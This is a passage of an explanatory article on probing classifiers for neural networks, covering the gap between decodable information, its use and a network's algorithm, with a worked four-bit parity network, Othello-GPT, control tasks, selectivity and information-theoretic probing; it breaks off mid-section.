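# Probing classifiers and tests for specific algorithms: what each can show about a neural network's internal computation

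## Three questions about a network: is the information there, is it used, and which algorithm uses it

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal state of a larger neural network. The property might be whether a word is a noun, or which object a photograph shows. If the probe predicts well on examples it did not see in training, the network's internal state carries information about the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015 work on word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers standing for words. Within three years, several groups were using it on representations of whole sentences and on translation systems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count probes among the most widely used tools for studying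 the internals of networks.

Many researchers also want to know how the network gets from its input to its answer. One way to describe this is to name an algorithm, a definite series of steps that each compute a definite quantity. If a probe finds one of those quantities inside the network, it does not follow that the quantity is there because the network runs the algorithm. Much of the literature concerns why this does not follow and what evidence would support that conclusion. An algorithm test starts with a stated algorithm and checks whether the network runs it.

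### Activations and the linear probe

A neural network is a numerical calculation divided into stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights learned in training, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The vector computed at a layer for a given input is called the activation at that layer, and each entry belongs to one unit, or neuron.

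Belinkov's notation distinguishes the original network from the probe. The original network f maps an input x, such as a piece of text, to an output, such as a sentiment label. At layer l it computes the activation f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, such as a part of speech. Researchers train f on one dataset and g on another that is labeled for z, so the score they report depends on two models and two datasets. The weights of f stay fixed while g learns, which is why people call the activations "frozen".

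Most probes are linear. With h for the activation, a linear probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where the matrix A has one row for each possible label and b is a vector of offsets. The probe learns both from examples. Softmax exponentiates each entry and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one, and these serve as the probabilities of the labels. For a yes-or-no property the whole thing comes down to comparing a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened such classifiers to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once, and they took care that the measuring never influenced the network.

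A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe can predict it from the activations on data outside the probe's training set. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), drawing on the earlier probing literature, distinguishes this from the broader question of whether the information is present at all. A more flexible probe may give a better estimate of whether the information is present in any form, while a linear probe tests for a particular, easily accessible form. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a page of raw computer code for the same lion. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to escape. Similarly, a network's later layers cannot add information about the input to what earlier layers passed on, but they can lose some of it and rearrange the rest so that a simple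 classifier can pick it out.

### What it takes to run an algorithm

"Algorithm" needs an equally precise definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, decline to draw a sharp boundary around the word, but they require that any candidate can be written as a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a function for each variable that gives its value from the values of certain others. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, one can set the inputs and then compute the other variables in order. An intermediate variable is one that the algorithm computes between input and output.

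Two algorithms can give the same output for every input and still be different, because they compute different things along the way. If someone sets a variable to a chosen value partway through a run and lets the remaining steps proceed, the algorithm determines the resulting output. A claim about a network's algorithm therefore covers both its behaviour on each input and what it would do after such a change.

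A claim that a network implements a particular algorithm has to include where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. An alignment map specifies which part of the activations stands for which variable and how to translate those activations into the variable's values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses the name "abstraction map" for a function that translates a network's states into an algorithm's states.

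### Readout, use and algorithm

Three claims about a network need to be distinguished. The readout claim is that a probe can recover a property from the activations at some layer. The use claim is that changing the information about the property in those activations would change the network's output. The algorithm claim is that the network runs a named algorithm in which the property is an intermediate variable. The algorithm claim implies the use claim if the variable affects the algorithm's output, and the use claim implies a readout claim if probes can take any form, not just linear, but neither converse holds.

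Showing that a probe can read information from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to the weak connection between the probe and the network. Researchers train the network once, extract its activations, and give them to the probe, and the network's own task plays no further part. Removing every layer after the one under study would not change the probe's score, yet whether the network uses the information depends entirely on those later layers. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

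Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty in studying brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode the category of an object people saw from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it.

The difference between showing that a network uses information and identifying the algorithm that uses it is harder to see, because an experiment that changes the network's output feels like an explanation. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if altering it alters behaviour, but several accounts of what it does may fit the same result. Their example comes from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once,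 whereas birds with permanent damage to the region recover after a while. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect of sudden silencing on downstream circuits, so the immediate loss of song is poor evidence about what the silenced region itself computes. They recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and using it to predict which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

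Decoding an algorithm's intermediate values from a network does not establish that the network uses that algorithm. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes an example in a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained to output the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The standard method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder on division by B. For the tens digit of 347, where B is 10 and D is 1, this gives 34.7, then 34, then 4. Quantities matching these steps were linearly decodable from plausible places in the network, which suggested that it used this method. But interventions indicated that the part of the network that formed the answer used early information about D, not the later quotient-like values, and that N, B and D stayed mostly separate until a late stage combined them.

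### Two algorithms for one task

Nobody knows the answers to these three questions in advance for a trained network, so an example small enough to check by hand is useful. The input is four bits, A1 to A4, and the task is to output 1 when the number of ones is even (including zero) and 0 otherwise.

Algorithm M compares neighbouring bits. It sets B1 to 1 if A1 equals A2 and to 0 if not, and sets B2 the same way from A3 and A4. It then sets C to 1 if B1 equals B2. Algorithm R instead compares A1 with A3 to get D1 and A2 with A4 to get D2, then sets C to 1 if D1 equals D2.

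M and R always agree on C. Both output 1 on input 0000. Flipping any single bit changes exactly one of B1 and B2, which changes M's output, and exactly one of D1 and D2, which changes R's. Every input can be reached from 0000 by flipping bits one at a time, so M and R both output 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. The full table needs only eight rows, because flipping all four bits together leaves every comparison unchanged.

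| Input | All bits flipped | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0001 | 1110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0010 | 1101 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0011 | 1100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0100 | 1011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0101 | 1010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0111 | 1000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Behavioural tests on this task cannot distinguish M from R, because the two algorithms give the same output on all sixteen possible inputs, but their internal computations have little in common. B1 and D1 match on exactly half the inputs, so knowing one does not help in guessing the other.

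Geiger and colleagues take M from a psychology test in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. Humans and chimpanzees pass, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. With three or more shapes, the answer can depend on which objects are paired. For example, triangle, square, triangle, circle gives two unequal pairs if one compares neighbours, but one equal and one unequal pair if one compares the way R does. With only two possible values, both pairings give the same answer, which is why bits make the harder test case.

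### A network that runs M

Geiger and colleagues built a small ReLU network by hand to carry out M, simplifying a larger one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). It takes the four bits as numbers x1 to x4. The first layer has four units:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)      h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)      h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
```

At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, and their sum is the absolute difference between x1 and x2: 0 if the bits are equal, 1 if they differ. The sum of h3 and h4 does the same for the other pair. The second layer compares the sums and also passes them along, and the output y combines the results:

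```
k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)      k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)                k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)
```

The network's answer is 1 if y is zero or less, and 0 if y is positive. If both pairs are equal, every unit is at zero and so is y. If one pair is equal and the other is not, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer is 0. If both pairs are unequal, k1 and k2 are zero, the sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, and y is again zero. If the two weights were +0.99 instead of −0.99, y would be 1.98 in this last case and the answer would be wrong. Any value above −1 and no greater than 0 gives the same sixteen answers.

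In the alignment map for the algorithm M, each x stands for the corresponding A. The pair h1 and h2 stands for B1, which is 1 when the two units are equal, and h3 and h4 stand for B2 in the same way. The output y stands for C. The second layer has no counterpart in M.

As published, the network has no place for R's variables. Its first layer is at zero throughout on 0000, 1111, 0011 and 1100, yet D1 is 1 on the first two of these inputs and 0 on the others, so no probe of any kind could recover D1 from h1 to h4. Four more units, which are an addition to Geiger and colleagues' design, change that:

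```
h5 = ReLU(x1 − x3)      h6 = ReLU(x3 − x1)
h7 = ReLU(x2 − x4)      h8 = ReLU(x4 − x2)
```

The new units' outgoing weights are all zero, so the units cannot affect the output on any input. A linear probe can still decode from them the comparisons that R would need.

On 0100, for instance, the first layer's activation is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The second layer computes (1, 0, 1, 0), y is 0.01, and the answer is 0, which is correct for an input with a single 1. In the first layer, the second entry is 1 because A1 and A2 differ, and the seventh is 1 because A2 and A4 differ. The activation alone doesn't show that the seventh entry is unused. To find that out, one has to inspect its outgoing weights or change its value and watch the output.

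## Readout experiments: what a probe's accuracy measures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token at each layer. Researchers therefore have to choose which layers and tokens to probe. Many studies use the last token, because its activation can depend on all the text before it. *LUMOS* (2026) does this to test whether a model's activations carry information about whether an answer is correct. It pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, runs the model on both, and saves the last token's activation at every layer. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) instead averages the activations over all tokens.

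With saved activations, the network has to process each example only once. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, an image classifier, but train probes on about 6,000 saved activations per second. Training adjusts the probe's matrix A and offsets b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. A probe with several layers can get stuck this way, which is one reason Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use them.

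An activation can have thousands of entries, enough for a linear probe to fit a small training set perfectly even if the labels are random. The probe therefore has to be scored on held-out examples, and the meaning of that score depends on how much they differ from the training examples. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) imagine training a decoder (the neuroscientist's word for a probe) on brain responses to one picture of a cat and one of a dog. If the test uses new measurements of the same two pictures, the decoder should succeed anywhere in the visual system, because different pictures produce different responses. Training on more pictures doesn't help if the test set repeats them. To show that a region separates cats from dogs, the test has to use cats and dogs that the decoder wasn't trained on.

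Related examples can also make a random split misleading. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a probe to identify which of nine sentences the researchers injected into a model's activations. In its main experiment, all trials that share a passage go into the same part of the split. Without such grouping, some probes in the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* scored below 50% on a yes-or-no property, with 3,000 statements about cities and activations of 5,120 entries. The experimenter suggested that true statements mentioning India, for example, might be overrepresented in the training part by chance. Because the full dataset was balanced, they would then be underrepresented in the test part, and a probe that had learned to associate India with truth would do worse than guessing.

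The last step is to compare scores. *LUMOS* fits a separate probe at each layer, picks the best layer on a development set, and reports the score on a test set not used for that choice. A single score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov asks whether 87.8 would be high or low, and lists possible baselines: always guessing the most common label, probing simpler representations such as static word embeddings, or probing a network with random weights. Human performance can serve as an upper bound. Control tasks, which use randomly assigned labels, help measure how much the probe itself contributes to the score.

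### Linear separability and depth

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image classifiers in 2016. They attached a probe to each of many layers and trained it to predict the same classes as the network. Some early layers of Inception v3 have a few million values, so they gave each probe a random selection of 1,000. For ResNet-50, they pooled the values across image positions.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the error of the ResNet-50 probes fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%. Probe error fell similarly smoothly with depth in Inception v3.

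The way the network is trained partly explains this trend. Training penalises errors in the final output, which the last layer computes with a linear classifier. To do well, the network therefore has to make the classes linearly separable in the activations just before that layer. The training objective doesn't require this of earlier layers, and Alain and Bengio called the increasing separability in those layers "purely an indirect consequence" of the constraint on the last layer. They still found the regularity of the trend surprising and thought it deserved more investigation.

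This explanation applies to the classes the network learns to predict, and gives no reason to expect other properties to follow the same curve. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probed language models for directions and orientations described in text. In one 28-layer model, accuracy rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight. Accuracy can also improve between layers without the network having learned anything. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers before the network was trained. Most of that gain came from the first ReLU.

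### Probing the four-bit network

The small network from the previous section runs algorithm M, in which B1 is 1 if the first two input bits are equal. It also has idle units that carry D1, a variable from the rival algorithm R that is 1 if the first and third bits are equal. There are only sixteen possible inputs, so one can check a probe on all of them.

No linear probe can recover B1 perfectly from the raw bits. Such a probe computes a weighted sum s of the bits and answers 1 if s is above a threshold t. Keep the third and fourth bits fixed, and write s(01) for the sum when the first bit is 0 and the second is 1. Then

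s(00) + s(11) = s(01) + s(10)

whatever the weights are. To be right in all four cases, the probe would need both sums on the left to be above t and both on the right to be at or below it, so the two sides could not be equal. (Reversing the inequality leads to the same contradiction.) Three out of four is possible. Answering 1 whenever x1 + x2 is below 0.5 fails only when both bits are 1. The best score over all sixteen inputs is therefore 12, or 75%. The usual training method does worse here: the cross-entropy is lowest with every weight at zero, which gives each answer a probability of one half.

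The problem disappears in the first layer, where a threshold of 0.5 on h1 + h2 always recovers B1 and the same threshold on h5 + h6 always recovers D1.

| Place in the network | Best linear probe for B1 | Best linear probe for D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| First layer, with idle units | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Second layer | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Output y | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

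At the first layer, B1 and D1 have the same score, although B1 is a step in the network's calculation and D1 has no effect on its answers. D1 is lost in the second layer because the idle units pass no information on. Even that difference is not a reliable sign that the network uses a variable, because copying h5 and h6 into two more idle units in the second layer would raise D1's score there to 16 too, without changing any answer.

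Something similar may happen in large models. B1 and D1 are both negations of an exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when two bits differ. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes experiments in which linear probes recovered XORs of seemingly unrelated features from the language model Llama-2-13B. One XOR combined whether a statement carried the name Alice with whether it contained "not". The experimenter saw no use for these combinations, but another participant replied that combining features with "not" might well help predict text. A third participant tried a different model and could decode each feature with more than 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, which a probe can reach by computing a plain "or".

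### Decoding from the retina

The raw bits determine B1, even though a linear probe cannot extract it from them. A non-linear probe with its own layer could include copies of h1 and h2 and score 16 of 16 at the input. With enough size and training data, it could do the same for D1 or any other property that the input determines. A perfect score from such a probe would therefore not be evidence about the network's own calculations.

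Information theory has a general statement of this. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y, measured in bits. The data processing inequality concerns a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. For any such chain,

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

A network computes its activations from its input, so no layer can hold more information about a property than the input does. If an unrestricted probe can find the property at some layer, another could find it in the input.

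*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a problem that neuroscientists sometimes call "decoding from the retina". A sufficiently powerful decoder might identify objects from activity in the retina, but this would not mean that the retina recognises objects. The paper adds that comparing layers doesn't help if every input produces a distinct activation at every layer, because a powerful enough probe can then extract the same properties from every layer.

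One response is to measure only the information that a limited observer can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes V-information, which counts what a chosen family V of predictors can extract. The paper gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are of little use to someone who cannot decrypt them. If V is the family of linear probes, the raw bits of the small network contain no usable information about B1, since the best linear probe gives each answer a probability of one half. The first layer contains one bit of usable information, although the ordinary mutual information is one bit in both places. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing can thus increase usable information without violating the data processing inequality.

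### For and against linear probes

The main argument for linear probes is that the next stage of processing could perform the same computation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a single downstream neuron with enough connections could extract whatever a linear decoder extracts, and that neuroscientists call such information "explicit". The argument applies directly to artificial networks, where each unit begins by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer. In the four-bit network, the second-layer unit k3 computes h1 + h2, the same sum that the probe for B1 uses.

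Even if a downstream unit could compute a property, there may be no unit that does. *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population* (2014) reports that a linear decoder could recover the position of a moving object from retinal activity. The researchers concluded that the retina represents position explicitly in this sense, but said their analysis did not establish whether the brain uses a linear decoder. So the retina problem remains with linear probes, though it affects far fewer properties.

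Ivanova and colleagues object that the resemblance is also incomplete. Most steps between layers are non-linear, so later processing may use information that no linear probe can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists several features with non-linear representations. Some recurrent language models represent a token's position in concentric shells, and a flat boundary cannot separate an inner shell from one that surrounds it. The language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe can still pick out each day, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. But it could not recover the day's number as a weighted sum, because days one and seven are neighbours on the circle.

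The choice between linear and non-linear probes sometimes makes little difference to the conclusions. In the viewpoint study, non-linear probes scored higher, but accuracy rose and fell over the same layers for both kinds. Belinkov mentions several earlier studies with the same pattern, though he calls the evidence somewhat anecdotal and warns that rankings can change once a control task is taken into account.

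### What a failed probe shows

Belinkov quotes early users of probes who took low accuracy to mean that a network does not represent the property. Barez and colleagues now list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. A low score shows that this kind of probe, trained on these data, did not find the property as labelled at this place in the network. The property might be present in another form or at another token. Establishing that it is absent from an activation requires stronger evidence. In the four-bit network, for example, the inputs 0000 and 0011 have different values of D1 but produce identical second-layer activations.

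The best-known failure of this kind involves Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever receiving a picture of the board. Linear probes for the state of each square performed poorly, but non-linear probes were highly accurate. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that there was one non-linear probe for each square, with the labels black, white and blank. These results suggested that the network had a non-linear representation of the board.

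*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes had done poorly because of the labels. With each square relabelled as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe could recover the board. The 2026 survey reports accuracies of 62–75% with the old labels and 99% with the new ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that accuracy with the new labels rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the deepest.

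The four-bit example shows why the labels matter. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Colour is therefore the same kind of comparison as B1, between whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot in general compute that comparison from its two parts, but a non-linear probe can, and the non-linear probes scored high partly because they made this comparison themselves.

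Even a successful linear probe can miss structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* returned to the Othello network and found that its board representation combines one set of vectors for squares with another for colours. One can reconstruct the separate linear probes from these shared vectors.

### Correlated properties

A probe can also predict a label by detecting a different property that correlates with it, because training rewards any predictive pattern in the activations. For example, Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for nouns and verbs may partly be detecting how common a word is.

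Held-out data do not protect against this if they contain the same correlation. Suppose someone probes the four-bit network only on the eight inputs whose second and third bits are equal. B1 and D1 always agree on these inputs, so a threshold on the idle units h5 and h6 predicts B1 perfectly, no matter how the data are split into training and held-out sets. The same probe is wrong on all of the other eight inputs, because B1 and D1 always disagree there.

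Researchers can test for suspected correlates. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, which studies how moral distinctions emerge during training, also fits a classifier that uses only the words in each text, weighted by how distinctive they are. On one of its datasets, the probe has to beat this classifier by at least ten percentage points. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest making new stimuli with only some of the candidate features. If a decoder separates cats from dogs, for example, pictures that preserve the ears but not the eyes could help show which feature supports the distinction. Such tests can rule out only the correlates that researchers have thought of.

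### What a readout claim has to specify

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. According to the 2026 survey, 447 new papers used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. The survey distinguishes a strong version, which covers all features networks use, from a weak version, which covers some. The circles and shells are counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant.

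The survey therefore proposes to replace the general hypothesis with claims about one feature z, in one model, at one location l, over one set of inputs D. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix A and offsets b make the average loss

E[loss(A·f_l(x) + b, z(x))] ≤ ε

for inputs x from D, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this just requires an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. Whether the network uses the representation is a separate claim in this scheme.

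On this definition, a result at one layer need not hold at another. The theoretical arguments for linear representations that the survey reviews apply to the last layer, but experiments often find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. One study of six properties, including truthfulness and sycophancy, found that linear probes worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. The survey treats the reason for this pattern as an open problem. It is also unclear why only some features are represented linearly, although one line of work has found that frequency in the training data matters. Relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, tend to have a linear form, while rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive, do not.

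## Control experiments: how much of the score belongs to the probe

A probe for parts of speech can succeed in more than one way. The network's activations may distinguish nouns from verbs, and the probe only has to find the distinction. Or the activations may only identify each word, and the probe may learn from its training examples which words are usually nouns. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so memorizing them one by one works well. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't reveal this memorization, because those sentences mostly contain words that were in the training examples.

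Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by rote learning alone. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had.

### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang used English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and assigned it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" draws the adverb tag, then "adverb" is the right answer for "dog" in every sentence, in both training and testing. Common tags were more likely to be drawn, so the tags were about as frequent as in the real task. Because the tags are assigned at random, grammar doesn't help predict them. A probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorize that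 word's tag, and its predictions for words missing from its training set are only guesses.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For the four-bit network from the previous sections, a probe flexible enough to learn any table of answers can recover B1 from the raw input bits on all 16 inputs. It would also score 16 out of 16 if each input had a random label, so its selectivity is zero.

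The main experiments probed the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model with two layers that combine each word with its context. The probes were trained on about 40,000 sentences. Some were linear, and others had one or two hidden layers of ReLU units.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
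| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, with a matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The six probes differ in accuracy by at most half a point on the real task, tagging parts of speech, but by almost 30 points on the control task, predicting random tags. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to it raised accuracy by 21.6 points on random tags and by 0.1 points on parts of speech, so the small gain on the real task may well come from the probe's extra capacity.

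Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, was the most popular way to limit the complexity of probes, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both non-linear probes on this task. Researchers normally use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that memorises each word's tag shows little gap when the same words appear in the test. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better. The probe then has to pass everything it takes from the activation through ten numbers, which is evidently enough to separate the parts of speech but makes it harder to keep thousands of words apart. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, as did a penalty on large weights, though only at some settings.

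The more flexible probes also made different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten with a hidden layer and compared their errors. The hidden layer helped most with telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as "rental equipment". But the probes with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspected that these probes were combining two clues, the word's plural ending and its status as a name, into a distinction that was absent from the network's own representation.

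### Grammatical links

The second task was to find, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". The control version randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. For this task, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words by multiplying one word's activation by a learned matrix and then by the other word's activation.

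The bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so it learned the random rules slightly better than the grammar. With two hidden layers the scores were 93.9% and 92.0%. These selectivities aren't comparable with those for parts of speech, because a probe has less to memorise when each word has one of three rules instead of one of 45 tags.

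Here a simpler probe was not clearly better. A strong penalty on large weights raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Probes with two hidden layers remained the most accurate, even after tuning for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, and that a non-linear probe can be justified in such cases. Dropout had failed to raise selectivity on parts of speech, but here it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7, so its effect depends on the task and the probe.

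### Comparing layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added a network that passes ELMo's vectors for individual words through an untrained layer with random weights.

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy (%) | Linear probe: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy (%) | One hidden layer: selectivity |
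|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, the first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. The first layer is closer to the vectors for individual words, which probably makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and look up its usual tag. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents them better.

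Accuracy alone also doesn't distinguish the second layer from random processing, since the non-linear probe scored 97.0% there and 97.1% on the untrained layer. But the probe was much worse at learning random tags from the second layer, so its accuracy on real tags there must depend more on something other than word identity. The evidence from grammatical links is mixed. Selectivity was higher on the second layer than on the untrained layer with the non-linear probe (1.4 against −1.0), but slightly lower with the bilinear one (6.2 against 6.7).

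### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple or selective probes. They took the goal of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a property T, such as part of speech, and an activation R. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about T, and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. The expected cross-entropy of a probe q, written H_q(T | R), can never be lower than that remaining uncertainty. So

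I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the true probabilities of the labels and the probabilities that the probe assigns. A better probe therefore gives a closer estimate, whatever its size, and deliberately choosing a weaker one makes the estimate worse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because the two are the same thing.

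The argument is sound, but it runs into the problem of "decoding from the retina". Pimentel and colleagues themselves proved that the activations of BERT, another language model, contain exactly as much information about such a property as the sentence does, assuming that no two words in context share an activation. They accepted that a perfect probe would therefore provide insight into language but not into the network. Researchers can still study how easily a probe extracts the information, and Pimentel and colleagues urged them to define this ease rigorously. That brings them close to Hewitt and Liang's position, because any measure of ease has to limit or penalise the probe.

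They still objected to control tasks. Random tags remove the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. They also asked why a good probe should be bad at memorising, given that memory for individual words is part of knowing a language. That is true of people and perhaps of networks, but the worry is whether the memory is in the network or in the probe. A network that has learned which words are nouns can mark them in its activations, but a probe can also learn the list from its own training data, and then its success shows only that the network can tell the words apart.

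Pimentel and colleagues used a different baseline. They replaced each activation with a fixed vector for the word alone, and measured how much more the activation revealed about the word's tag. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was initially 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with a static word embedding from fastText, and to 0.23 bits with an activation from multilingual BERT. Context therefore contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.

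BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In theory the difference can't be negative, so the results in the other six show that even the best of 50 probes can fall short when training data are limited. On a second task, labelling grammatical relations such as subject and object, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by 12% at most. These results are a different kind of evidence for Hewitt and Liang's concern about tagging, since a word by itself gives a probe nearly all the information it needs.

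### Charging the probe for what it learns

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed including the probe's complexity in its score. According to Barez and colleagues, this method applies the minimum description length principle and treats a property as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it accurately.

The principle treats learning as compression. Suppose two people both have the activations, and one wants to send the other all the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, because the sender has little left to correct. But the sender must also convey what the probe has learned, so memorising the labels adds many bits. If 10,000 words each have one of 45 equally likely random tags, a complete list of the tags takes 10,000 × log₂ 45, or about 55,000 bits. Unlike accuracy, description length includes the bits needed to convey what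 the probe has memorised.

Description length gives "easy to extract" a definite meaning, as does V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes can extract. Using description length also removes the need to pick a single probe size, although the total still depends on how one encodes the probe.

### A control task that depends on the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which a control task can't be interpreted as intended, as a measure of what the probe can learn by itself. To avoid using a separate classifier, they give the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question and read the label off the model's next-token prediction. GPT-2's weights stay fixed, but training adjusts a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the text so that the model produces the right kind of answer.

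They compared this with ordinary linear and non-linear probes, on the real task and on a control task that assigned each word a random tag. They then repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

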